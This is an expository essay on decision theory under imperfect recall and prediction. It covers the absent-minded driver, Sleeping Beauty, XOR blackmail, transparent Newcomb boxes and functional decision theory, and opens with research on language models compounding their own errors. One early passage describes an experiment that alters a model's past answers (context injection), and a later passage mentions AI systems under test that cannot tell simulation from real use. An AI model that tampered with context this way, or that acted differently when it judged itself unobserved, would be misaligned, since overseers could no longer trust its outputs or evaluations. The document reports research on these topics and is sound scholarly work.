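On long tasks, one mistake can make the next more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this *self-conditioning*. They gave models a list of words with a number for each. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. They rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model added correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so earlier mistakes didn't automatically make later answers wrong.

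With an error-free history, the largest models were nearly perfect at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the history contained more errors, even in the larger models.

The two-box error could produce this if the hidden fact is how careful the writer is. Suppose 90% of the texts a model learned from are by careful writers, who get 1% of their sums wrong, and 10% are by careless ones, who get 30% wrong. The chance that the first sum is wrong is 3.9%. If it is wrong, the writer is careless with probability 0.03/0.039, or 77%, and the chance that the next sum is wrong rises to 23%. This is a sensible prediction about a stranger's text, but if a model uses it to produce its own next answer, one error makes another more likely. If the model treated its error as an intervention, the chance would stay at 3.9%.

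However, there are simpler explanations. Language models learn to continue whatever pattern they see, which is also how they learn a task from a few examples in a prompt. Sinha and colleagues think self-conditioning may come from the same tendency. Mistakes from other sources can have a similar effect. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models wrong solutions, mostly written by other models, and asked them to check these before solving the problem. Accuracy typically fell by 10% to 20%. On one set of hard competition problems, the small GPT-OSS-20B dropped from 52% to 18% after seeing one wrong solution, while the much stronger Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%. Telling the models that the solution was wrong didn't restore their accuracy. The drop didn't come from models treating their own act as an expert's, because the solution wasn't presented as theirs and they had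 been told it was wrong.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had the model Qwen3-8B number each record it processed. After about 100 records, Serval added 10 to the number in one of the model's past answers. The model continued from the altered number in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the true count came before every later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs. The model may just be adding one to the previous number, as you would when numbering a list, without drawing any conclusion about the world.

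Some repetition may come from too little information about one's own past acts. *DeLoop* (2026) studied agents that repeat an action they have already tried and get the same result. Replacing the history with a summary raised the rate of such loops from 29.0% to 57.3% in Qwen3-8B. If the agent had looped only because it gave its past acts too much weight, a shorter account of them should have reduced the looping. This possibility also makes it harder to say how common self-conditioning is in practice. Sinha and colleagues reviewed failures on three tests of AI agents and judged that 20%, 33% and 48% of them resembled self-conditioning, but they were looking for repeated mistakes, which an agent that has lost track of its actions also makes.

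### Feedback in language models

Training with feedback seems to help language models as well. Sinha and colleagues found no self-conditioning in Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before each answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. These models had gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its own attempts. But the system also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models didn't refer back to their old answers. Other models also did better when shown only the most recent turns, so part of the benefit may come from ignoring the history. That would explain why Cheng and colleagues still found an effect when they told reasoning models to examine the wrong solution.

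Tsui found that reasoning models correct their own mistakes about as well as a user's, and sometimes better. Training an ordinary model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced the gap between how well it corrected a user's mistakes and its own by 76.0%. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the gap by 89.3% on average without any training, so the models already had the ability to correct themselves. *DeLoop* trained agents on loops from their own past runs, which cut their loop rate from 57.3% to 6.1% without lowering their task success.

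*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) describes a test much like the slot-machine one. Models saw a history in which a random player had pressed one of ten buttons many times. The smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when its reward was low, but the 27B version did so only 14% of the time. This suggests that the small model was mostly copying, because if the cause were the two-box error, a larger model trained on the same kind of data should make it too. Douglas and colleagues stress that even a perfect predictor of the expert makes that error. Reinforcement learning reduced how often the model chose the most frequent button from 70% to 35% when the history contained at most ten repetitions, but the rate stayed high after many repetitions.

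Feedback doesn't guarantee good exploration either. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that language models trained on similar games lost less overall than the untrained model, but more often abandoned the best option permanently. An agent can make this mistake without treating its own picks as evidence. If the best machine pays nothing at first and another pays well, an agent that always picks the machine with the highest average payout so far may never return to the best one.

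## The absent-minded driver: the same knowledge at two different times

The imitator treated its own pick as evidence about something that hadn't influenced the pick. A forgetful agent can make the opposite mistake and overlook how much her situation depends on her own plan. The standard example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A driver is in a bar, planning her trip home. To get home, she has to take the highway and leave it at the second exit, which is worth 4 to her. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If she never leaves the highway, she ends up at a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same, and when she reaches one, she won't remember whether she has already passed another. She knows all this at the bar. What should she plan to do?

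She can't plan to continue at the first exit and leave at the second, because she won't know which is which. Always leaving is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. Tossing a coin at every exit is better, since it gets her home a quarter of the time and is worth 1.25. In general, if she continues with probability p at each exit, her plan is worth

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

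An agent has *imperfect recall* if she loses information she once had. The driver has an extreme form of it, *absentmindedness*, because she can't tell whether she has already faced the decision in front of her. Piccione and Rubinstein credit the mathematician John Isbell with a 1957 proof that only absentminded agents can do better by randomising than by following the best plan that leaves nothing to chance.

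### A credence that comes from the plan

The driver comes to an exit. If she made this trip 300 times following her plan, she would reach the first exit 300 times and the second 200 times. So she gives credence 300/500, or 0.6, to being at the first.

Now she reconsiders. If she continues with probability p from here on, she can expect V(p) if this is the first exit and 4(1 − p) + p if it's the second. With the credence of 0.6, that comes to

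0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p².

The best choice now appears to be p = 1/3, with an expected payoff of 1.8, compared with 1.6 for keeping to her plan. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 averages only 1 per trip, less than the 4/3 from the original plan. She now wants to switch to a worse plan, even though her preferences haven't changed since she left the bar and she knew then that she would come to an exit.

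The mistake is to hold the 0.6 fixed. She came to the second exit 200 times only because she continued past the first exit two thirds of the time. If she continued a third of the time, she would come to it 100 times, and her credence in being at the first exit should be 0.75. Correcting the figure afterwards and reconsidering doesn't help. With 0.75, p = 1/2 appears best. Updating the credence again gives 5/12, and the revisions settle at 4/9, which is worth about 1.19. Piccione and Rubinstein note that this is the only plan a driver would keep after this kind of review.

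Letting the credence vary with p during the comparison isn't enough either. A commenter on a forum post by Wei Dai, *The Absent-Minded Driver*, works this out. The credence is 1/(1 + p), so the expected payoff at an exit is

(V(p) + p × (4 − 3p)) / (1 + p) = 2V(p) / (1 + p).

This formula is highest at about p = 0.53, where the plan is worth 1.275. The commenter attributes this to double counting. A trip past both exits includes two decisions but yields only one payoff, which the formula counts at each exit. The formula then divides by the average number of exits per trip, 1 + p, which penalises plans that are more likely to continue.

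Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that the trouble starts with Leonard Savage's classic theory of decision, which treats a state of the world as independent of what the agent does. But "I am at the second exit" can be true only if the driver continued at the first. Here E is "I come to an exit", which is certain from the start. L(E) happens once on some trips and twice on others, and her plan determines how often.

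### Changing only the present act

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in a paper also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. They hold that at an exit the driver decides only what to do there, not what to do at the other one. They add that she knows the same reasoning applies at both. She should therefore assume that she follows her plan at the other exit and ask whether a different act now would be better:

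- Leaving is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.
- Continuing is worth 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

Since the two acts are equally good, she has no reason to abandon the plan. She can hold the 0.6 probability fixed this time, because a single act now doesn't change how she got here.

The equality follows from the slope of V(p). For any plan p, continuing is better than leaving by (4 − 6p)/(1 + p), and 4 − 6p is the slope of V(p). So continuing looks better exactly when a slightly higher p would improve the plan, and at the best plan, where the slope is zero, the two options are equally good. Piccione and Rubinstein already included this approach in their original paper and proved that a best plan always passes the test.

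Their proof allows the driver to randomise. If she can't, her best plan is always to continue, which makes her equally likely to be at either exit. Leaving just this once then looks worth 2, compared with 1 for continuing, so the plan isn't stable. Always leaving isn't stable either, because she would be certain she was at the first exit, and continuing once would take her home. Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox is strongest here, and see no reason why a rational agent must be able to randomise.

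Piccione and Rubinstein also question the repair in their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997). Aumann and colleagues had said that only a "mysterious psychic process" could let the driver control what she does at the other exit from this one. Piccione and Rubinstein ask what mysterious process would convince her that changing her mind now is no evidence about what she will do in identical circumstances. This is the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory. A driver who holds her act at the other exit fixed reasons like a causal decision theorist, while one who expects to do the same at both exits reasons like an evidential one.

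A diagram can show the two ways of reasoning. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) gives the driver's plan its own node, with an arrow to each act:

plan → act at the first exit

plan → act at the second exit

There is also an arrow from the first act to the second, since she reaches the second exit only if she continues at the first. Aumann and colleagues change one act while holding the plan fixed, whereas the evidential driver changes the plan and both acts with it. A diagram can show this difference only if it includes the plan. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) points out that an ordinary diagram also looks the same for an agent who forgets only what she did and for one who forgets whether she has acted at all.

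Other researchers replied to the puzzle by changing the description of the driver. Itzhak Gilboa models her as two separate agents, each equally likely to be the one at the first exit. The best plan is an equilibrium of their game, but so is an arrangement in which one agent always leaves and the other always continues, which has an expected payoff of 2 that no absent-minded driver can achieve. Joseph Halpern assumes that whenever the driver reviews her plan, she is at the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein ask why a driver who reviews her plan and decides to keep it couldn't be at the second exit.

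### Two rules for where you are

The credence of 0.6 came from counting visits to each exit. This is the *self-indication* rule: your credence in being at a particular point should be proportional to how many times, on average, you are there. The *self-sampling* rule starts with whole trips. You give each possible trip its ordinary probability, then divide that equally among the points on the trip where you might be. (Some versions of self-sampling count other observers or moments as well. This one counts only those you can't distinguish from your own.)

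Of the driver's 300 trips, 100 include only the first exit and 200 include both. Under self-sampling, she counts all of the 100 and half of the 200 toward the first exit, so her credence that she is there is 200/300, or 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein consider both rules reasonable and don't choose between them.

The same two rules lead to different answers in *Sleeping Beauty*, a puzzle the philosopher Adam Elga discussed in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, the probability she should give to heads is 1/3 under self-indication and 1/2 under self-sampling. She knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once, so "Beauty wakes during the experiment" rules out nothing. She learns "I am awake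 now", a fact about an agent at a time, which holds at one time if the coin landed heads and at two if it landed tails. A list of possible worlds doesn't include facts of this kind, so conditioning on which worlds are possible can't settle her answer.

Piccione and Rubinstein use a decision with this structure to show how self-sampling can cost money. Each time Beauty wakes, someone offers her a bet that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. With credence 1/2 in heads, she expects to gain 5 cents from each bet. But if she always accepts, she loses $2 over the two days on tails, for an average loss of 45 cents. An evidential decision theorist with the same credence avoids this loss because she takes accepting now as a sign that she accepts on both days. A causal decision theorist avoids it by using credence 1/3. An evidential decision theorist who used 1/3 would be too cautious. If the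 prize were $3, always accepting would gain 50 cents on average, but she would decline because she would expect to lose 33 cents (1/3 × $3 − 2/3 × $2).

The driver's case has the same pattern. The table gives the probability of continuing that each combination supports, with that plan's true value in brackets.

| | Change only the present act (CDT) | Change the whole plan (EDT) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | 0.67 (1.333) | 0.53 (1.275) |
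| Self-sampling | 0.74 (1.316) | 0.67 (1.333) |

So each decision theory needs its own rule for credence. Piccione and Rubinstein's proof covers CDT with self-indication. According to *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Jessica Taylor showed the same for a broader class of problems in which the agent has no memory, and Caspar Oesterheld then found the matching result for EDT with self-sampling. Oesterheld credits the philosophers R. A. Briggs (2010) and Wolfgang Schwarz (2015) with making that point earlier.

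In Oesterheld's calculation, the driver divides the probability of each trip among the exits on it, multiplies each share by the trip's payoff, and adds up the results. The shares of each trip add up to its original probability, so the total is V(p), the same value she would have calculated at the bar. This works, but the decision doesn't depend on her credence about where she is. Wei Dai asks in a forum post why she shouldn't just follow the best plan, either remembering it or working it out again at the exit. This updateless choice gives the right answer without using the probability that she is at the first exit, which Dai admits is unsatisfying if you want an account of what she should believe.

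The two rules also differ on what the trip is worth once it has begun. The driver values it at 4/3 in the bar. At an exit, she values it at 1.6 under self-indication but still at 4/3 under self-sampling. Adam Grove and Halpern saw a second paradox in the higher value, because at an exit she would refuse an offer of 4/3 to quit, though she considered that offer fair in the bar. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann and colleagues give an example in which acting on such a shift is profitable. A passenger's trip ends at the first exit half the time and at the second a quarter of the time, and otherwise goes all the way. A $30 lottery ticket pays $100 if she goes all the way. One ticket bought at the start loses $5 on average. But if she buys a ticket at every exit she reaches, she gains $5 a trip on average, because a ticket bought at the second exit wins half the time.

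### Stable plans that are bad

A plan can pass the test of Aumann and colleagues without being good. In a comment on *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Wei Dai changes the payoffs to 1 for leaving at the first exit, 0 for leaving at the second and 2 for never leaving. The plan is then worth 1 − p + 2p², so the driver should always continue. But if she expects always to leave, she is certain that she is at the first exit. If she continued this once, she would leave at the second exit and get 0 instead of 1, so she leaves.

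| Probability of continuing | Leave now | Continue now | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

All three plans are stable for a causal decision theorist who uses self-indication, including the middle one, which is the worst she could have. An evidential decision theorist who uses self-sampling compares whole plans, so she always continues. Dai calls the causal reasoning "obviously crazy". The causal driver expects to leave at the second exit only because she can't change both acts together. A defender can say that, given this expectation, she is right about what a single act would achieve.

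The original payoffs can cause the same trouble if someone at every exit offers the driver 1.5 to quit. Always accepting would give her 1.5 per trip. But a causal decision theorist who is following the best of her earlier plans values leaving and continuing at 1.6 each. She therefore refuses the offer and averages 4/3 per trip.

Abram Demski wrote in *CDT=EDT=UDT* that EDT with self-sampling and CDT with self-indication were both equivalent to updateless choice, but corrected this after a comment from Dai. Dai ranks updateless choice first, EDT with self-sampling second, and CDT with self-indication last. EDT comes second because it coordinates only decisions that look the same to the agent. Suppose you put your keys either in a drawer or on a hook at night, and in the morning you can't remember which. Finding them on the hook is worth 2, finding them in the drawer 1, and looking in the wrong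 place 0. If you expect to look in the drawer, you should put them there, and if you expect to have put them there, you should look there. Because you can tell night from morning, changing one choice leaves the other as it was, so the worse plan of using the drawer is stable under both theories. Piccione and Rubinstein give a more abstract example with the same structure.

Vincent Conitzer shows in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) that an agent using EDT can lose money if it also treats distinguishable decisions as evidence about each other. Beauty may wake in a white room or a black one, and someone can choose bets that together guarantee her a loss. She could avoid the loss by ignoring what her choice in a white room suggests about her choice in a black one. But that would be unreasonable if, as Conitzer imagines, a brain scan showed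 that the colour doesn't influence how she decides.

The best plan is guaranteed to be stable only if the driver's information divides her decision points into separate groups, as it does when both exits always look the same. The unmarked clock violated this condition. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board drops it and constructs a case where the best plan fails the test of Aumann and colleagues. Board also shows that an agent with more information may do worse.

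### Finding the best plan

Deciding on a plan in advance avoids these traps if you can find the best plan. With one kind of exit, finding it takes a line of algebra. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) shows that in general the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast on large problems. The value of a plan is always a polynomial in the agent's probabilities, like 4p − 3p², and the paper shows how to turn any polynomial into a decision problem of this kind. A fast way to find the best plan would therefore also be a fast way to maximise any polynomial over sets of probabilities.

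Their results also show that every best plan is stable under EDT with self-sampling, and that every plan stable under EDT with self-sampling is stable under CDT with self-indication, but neither statement holds in reverse. As in the driver's case, the plans stable under CDT with self-indication are exactly those that satisfy the standard slope conditions for a maximum. A computer can therefore look for one by repeatedly adjusting a plan in the direction that improves it, although the plan it finds may be poor.

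*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 61 problems. A commercial program that guarantees the best plan finished only on tiny ones. The researchers then looked for stable plans using *regret matching*, a method known from large two-player games. It favours acts that would have done better so far. Regret matching was consistently faster than the usual slope-following methods, often by orders of magnitude, and found plans at least as good.

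Forgetting can be deliberate. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an AI system that looks for blood donors and must delete the medical details of anyone unsuitable. Another example is an AI system under test that mustn't be able to tell a simulation from real use. The forgetful agent can also be a group. Isbell considered an organisation whose members share a goal but can't always communicate, so one member may act without knowing what another has done. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) treats problems about such teams as equivalent to problems about a single forgetful agent, and mentions earlier work that applied this to partners bidding in bridge.

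When forgetful players compete, there may be no set of plans in which each player's whole plan is best against the others'. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extend to these games the test of changing only the present act, and prove that some set of plans always passes it. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) also states that such a set, called a causal equilibrium, always exists.

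In all these results, the agent's other decisions are made by herself or by exact copies of her. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study looser connections. Dorothea and her twin Theodora are in a prisoner's dilemma, but Theodora decides twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 5 if only she defects, 2 if both defect and 0 if only Theodora does. She thinks Theodora will tend to act as she does, but less decisively. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

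1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

This is what you would get if Theodora consulted three copies of Dorothea each time and followed the majority with probability 5/6. There would then be six copies besides Dorothea. Under self-indication, Dorothea gives credence 6/7 to being one of the copies, whose choices can influence Theodora. With this credence, CDT has three stable policies. Cooperating with probability 0.88 is worth about 2.19 and is the best policy available. Always defecting is worth about 2.08. Cooperating with probability 0.36 is worth about 1.68 and is the worst.

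Cooper and colleagues can find suitable credences whenever the other party's behaviour changes smoothly with the agent's policy. If that behaviour can jump, for example because a predictor reacts only when a probability passes some threshold, they show that in some cases no reasonable credence about where the agent is will reconcile CDT with the best policy.

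## The blackmail letter and the transparent boxes: when what you see depends on what you would do

The absent-minded driver's plan determines how often she comes to an exit. A predictor can create a tighter connection, by showing you something only if you would react to it in a certain way. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, give this example. You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. A predictor who is always right and never lies finds out whether the rumour is true. She then sends you a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if exactly one of these is true:

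- Your house has termites.
- You would pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains this rule. If it arrives, should you pay?

Soares and Levinstein call the case XOR Blackmail, after the logical term for "exactly one of the two". Yudkowsky, in *termite dilemma*, objects that this isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. The predictor makes no threat and didn't put the termites there.

There are four combinations of letter and termites, and each is possible for only one kind of person:

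| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | only if you would refuse | only if you would pay |
| No letter | only if you would pay | only if you would refuse |

A recipient who would refuse to pay can therefore conclude from the letter that there are termites, while one who would pay can conclude that there are none. Let p be the probability of termites before any letter arrives.

| Policy | Termites | No termites | Expected cost | Cost if p = 0.1 |
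|---|---|---|---|---|
| pay if the letter comes | no letter, lose $1,000,000 | letter, lose $1,000 | $1,000,000p + $1,000(1 − p) | $100,900 |
| refuse if it comes | letter, lose $1,000,000 | no letter, lose nothing | $1,000,000p | $100,000 |

A policy of paying costs $1,000(1 − p) more on average than a policy of refusing. It changes when the letter comes but not how many houses have termites.

### Paying for good news

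An evidential decision theorist who has received the letter compares her expected losses conditional on the letter and each choice. She loses $1,000 and has no termites if she pays, and loses $1,000,000 because she has termites if she refuses, so she pays. A causal decision theorist reasons that her choice can't affect whether she has termites. If her credence in termites is t, her expected loss is $1,000,000t + $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000t if she refuses, so she refuses whatever t is.

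EDT recommends paying even if the predictor is imperfect. Suppose she predicts correctly only 51% of the time, and p is 0.1. Given the letter, the probability of termites is 10.4% if you refuse and 9.6% if you pay. That difference is worth about $7,200, far more than the $1,000 payment.

The tickle defence doesn't help EDT here, as Soares and Levinstein point out. The termites don't influence your choice through a desire that you could notice. The connection comes from the letter, which is a collider:

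termites → letter ← what you would do

What you would do is no evidence about termites until the letter arrives. Your choice is then evidence about them, even if you know your own desires perfectly.

A defender of EDT can answer that once the letter has arrived, only two of the four combinations remain, and the one in which you pay is much better. Of 1,000 homeowners who would pay, 900 get the letter and lose $1,000 each. Of 1,000 who would refuse, 100 get it and lose $1,000,000 each. But this compares people with sound houses to people with infested ones. The 1,000 who would pay also include 100 people with termites, who never got a letter. People who pay are better off only if you leave out everyone who didn't get a letter, whereas in Newcomb's problem, people who take one box are richer on average than people who take both, whichever way you count.

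David Lewis accused EDT of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think the letter supports this charge, but they prefer an example without an exotic predictor. John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, a light comes on. It is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads, and otherwise it is green. When John sees red, he may pay $1 to make the light red in any later round, however the coin landed. His captors then erase his memory of the round. He knows that he'll choose the same way every time he sees red, and he sees red now.

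Paying can't change how the coin landed. But if John is someone who pays, the light he sees may be the rigged one, so it is weaker evidence of tails. Under self-indication, his credence in torture is 90% if he refuses and about 87% if he pays, so an evidential decision theorist who cares enough about torture will pay. Under self-sampling, the rule that suits EDT in the driver's case, his credence is 84% whether or not he pays, so he keeps his dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein admit that their argument depends on how credences should work when memory fails. The letter is a firmer counterexample in one respect, because it doesn't depend on that dispute.

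### A learner that pays

An agent that uses causal decision theory needs to know what its acts affect, and it can get this wrong if it tries to learn it from experience. In one proposed version of the theory, the agent treats an event as an effect of its act if learning about the event would change the probability it gives to that act. The reason is that the agent knows the state of its own deliberation, so learning about earlier events should give it no further information about what it will do.

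This test fails in the case of the blackmail letter. Once the letter has arrived, if the agent learned that there are termites, it would be certain that it will refuse, and if it learned that there are none, it would be certain that it will pay. The agent therefore treats the termites as an effect of refusing, and pays.

Such an agent may also refuse for a bad reason, namely that it is very confident it will pay. Learning agents often need a rule that makes them try different acts. Suppose this agent's rule is to do something else whenever it is more than 95% sure of what it will do, and 1 house in 1,000 has termites. If the agent would often pay, nearly all the letters it gets are about houses without termites, and it learns that it nearly always pays when a letter comes. Its confidence passes 95%, so the rule makes it refuse. It ends up willing to pay only about 2% of the time, which is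 just enough to keep its confidence at the limit and is close to the best policy.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose a theory that recommends both refusing the letter and taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Under *functional decision theory* (FDT), you should treat your choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function and pick the output that would have the best results. Two working calculators both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. Similarly, you and someone who predicts you well may be working out the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*.

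The formula that Soares and Levinstein give differs from CDT's in only one place. The expected utility of an act a is

U(a) = Σ P(s | do(my decision function outputs a)) × u(a, s),

where s ranges over states of the world and u(a, s) is the utility of doing a in state s. CDT has do(I perform a) instead. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, changing the output changes the prediction too, so one box is worth $990,000 and two are worth $11,000. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion doesn't compute anything about your decision, so you smoke.

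In the letter case, changing the output changes the prediction, and therefore whether the letter comes, but it doesn't change whether there are termites. Paying and refusing then have the values of the two policies in the table, so you refuse. Yudkowsky adds that someone who would refuse benefits from this, because the only letters she can ever receive are free and accurate warnings of termites.

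In *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website, an anonymous reader raises a natural objection, suggesting that the best strategy beforehand is never to pay, but that once you have the letter, it is to pay. Nate Soares answers that paying wastes $1,000 at either time. Even with the letter in your hand, he says, you should compare the two outputs across all the situations you might have been in, without first updating on the letter.

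The reader also suspects that the problem contradicts itself, because if you have no termites and are holding the letter, you already cannot refuse. Soares agrees that some branches you consider are impossible, but replies that this is true of every decision a deterministic agent makes, because it will do only one of the things it considers. He thinks choosing well means making the bad outcomes the impossible ones.

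He illustrates this with an agent who must choose between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike her brain and make her do the opposite of what she normally would, and she would then have to pay $1,000 for a hospital visit. She also knows that she will take the $100 if and only if a ray strikes her. An evidential decision theorist normally takes the $1, so this is true of her. A causal or functional decision theorist normally takes the $100 without being struck, so it would be false of her and she could never have known it. What an agent can learn about her own conduct therefore depends partly on how she makes decisions.

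### Two full boxes

CDT and FDT agree about the letter but disagree about Newcomb's problem when both boxes are transparent. In the version in *CDT=EDT=UDT*, the small box contains $100. The predictor first runs a perfect simulation of you, in which you see $1,000 in the large box. If the simulated you takes only the large box, the real you finds $1,000 in it. Otherwise, the real you finds it empty.

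| On seeing two full boxes, you would | Large box in reality | You get |
|---|---|---|
| take only the large box | full | $1,000 |
| take both | empty | $100 |

You see two full boxes. If you condition on what you see, taking both gives you $1,100 and taking only the large one gives you $1,000, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking both. The predictor can foresee this, so people who follow either theory find the large box empty. Yudkowsky and Soares work through the same problem with $1,000 and $1,000,000. An agent who follows FDT considers what her function should output when its input is a full box, rather than conditioning on seeing one. That output also determines what the simulation does, so she takes only the large box and gets the larger prize.

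Conditioning causes a further problem if the predictor is perfect. The real you sees a full large box only if you will leave the small one behind. So once you are certain that the box is really full, you must also be certain that you will take only that box, and the expected value of taking both is undefined. Demski considers a learning agent in this position. It never sees what happens when it takes both full boxes, so it can keep believing anything about the result, and its initial assumptions determine what it does. If it also has a rule to do something else whenever it is too sure of what it will do, then that rule, not the money, leads it to take both boxes, which is the wrong choice.

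Demski traces the problem to the diagram behind the argument that CDT and EDT agree. In that diagram, observations determine the agent's epistemic state, which determines her act. To represent someone who sees a full box, you set the observation to "the large box is full" and condition on it, so the model treats the box as full. But the simulated copy also sees a full box. Let E be the fact that the large box really contains $1,000. Even when E is false, the copy has the same experience as someone who has learned E. A model that conditions on E cannot represent the thought "I see a full box, but I may be the copy".

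Suppose you allow that you might be the copy. You care how much money the real you takes home in either case, and you expect to take only the large box. The copy and the real person then each see two full boxes once, so under self-indication you are equally likely to be either.

| | You are the copy | You are real | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the large box | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
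| Take both | $100 | $1,100 | $600 |

CDT now recommends taking only the large box, as it would whenever you were more than 10% confident of being the copy. If you had expected to take both, you would be certain of being the copy, because the real you would never see a full large box. Taking only the large box would then raise what the real you gets from $100 to $1,100.

This changes the recommendation but not CDT itself, because it only adds doubt about what you have seen. Demski thinks you could probably add this doubt to the diagram, but that the result would be awkward.

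### Predictors that do not simulate

The table depends on the predictor's method. Suppose instead of running a simulation, she looks up what people with your background have done. Then nobody but you sees two full boxes, so you have no reason to doubt that you are real, and CDT again recommends taking both. Neal makes the same distinction between a simulator and a statistician in the original Newcomb's problem.

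FDT requires only that the predictor's prediction depend on the same function as your choice, as the outputs of two calculators depend on the same sum. The predictor need not contain anyone who has experiences. But it's hard to say when a prediction and a choice depend on the same function. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, ask how an agent can recognise its own algorithm in someone else, perhaps in another programming language or in disguise. They also consider an opponent who copies the agent's move 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. We can easily draw a diagram of that opponent because we know how he works, but nobody has a general method for drawing such diagrams. A predictor who relies on your age and profession may not be computing anything like your decision function, even if she is usually right.

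The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects the appeal to copies altogether. When a reader of his *On Functional Decision Theory* raised the suggestion that the person facing such a choice may be only a hypothetical version of herself, Schwarz replied that he was sure he was the real one, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. That is a good reply if the predictor relies on statistics, but a weaker one if the predictor runs perfect simulations, because the simulated Schwarz would be just as sure.

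### The happy dance

FDT and updateless choice both evaluate what you would do on seeing something, so they need probabilities that are conditional on a policy. One might expect to get them by conditioning on the sentence "if I see this, I do that". *The Happy Dance Problem* (2017) shows why this fails. You may or may not receive $1,000. If you do, you can perform a happy dance, which is embarrassing and costs you the equivalent of $100. Dancing has no effect on whether you receive the money. You happen to think that you will probably dance:

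| | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| no money | 0.5 | $0 |
| money, and you don't dance | 0.1 | $1,000 |
| money, and you dance | 0.4 | $900 |

In elementary logic, "if I get the money, I dance" is false only if you get the money and don't dance, so conditioning on it removes the second row. The probability of money becomes 0.4/0.9, and the policy of dancing seems to be worth $400. Conditioning on "if I get the money, I don't dance" removes the third row. The probability of money drops to 0.1/0.6, and not dancing seems to be worth only about $167. So you decide to dance only because you already expected to.

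The mistake arises because both sentences are true whenever there is no money, so conditioning on either one removes only possibilities in which you are paid. Conditioning on the sentence for the policy you didn't expect to follow removes more of them, which makes it look as if following that policy would make you poor.

You could instead leave the probability of money alone and change only the probability that you dance if you get it. Dancing is then worth $450 and not dancing $500, which is right. But if you do this with the transparent boxes, the probability that the large box is full stays the same whatever your policy. Taking both boxes then looks $100 better to anyone who sees the large box full, but taking both is the wrong policy for that problem.

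*The Happy Dance Problem* proposes adding facts about what your program would do on each input, which are true or false even if you never receive that input. Suppose you are 80% confident that you are a dancer in this sense, and this is independent of whether there is money. Conditioning on being a dancer then removes equal probability from the worlds with money and the worlds without, so the probability of money stays at 0.5. With the transparent boxes, your policy is correlated with the contents of the large box because the predictor has examined your program, so conditioning on the policy changes the probability that the box is full. This gives the right answer in both cases, but it doesn't explain where the belief in the correlation comes from, as *The Happy Dance Problem* acknowledges.

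FDT has a related difficulty. If your decision function outputs "refuse", then "it outputs pay" is a mathematical falsehood, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a falsehood. Soares and Fallenstein show how this can cause a program that searches for proofs about the outcome of each act to err. Suppose an agent is built to always choose Low, worth 1, over Medium, worth 2, and High, worth 3. Because the agent provably never chooses Medium, one can also prove that if it chooses Medium, it gets 3. A program searching for the agent's best option may then pick Medium instead of High. The program avoids this error when it analyses itself, but Soares and Fallenstein still find the result troubling.

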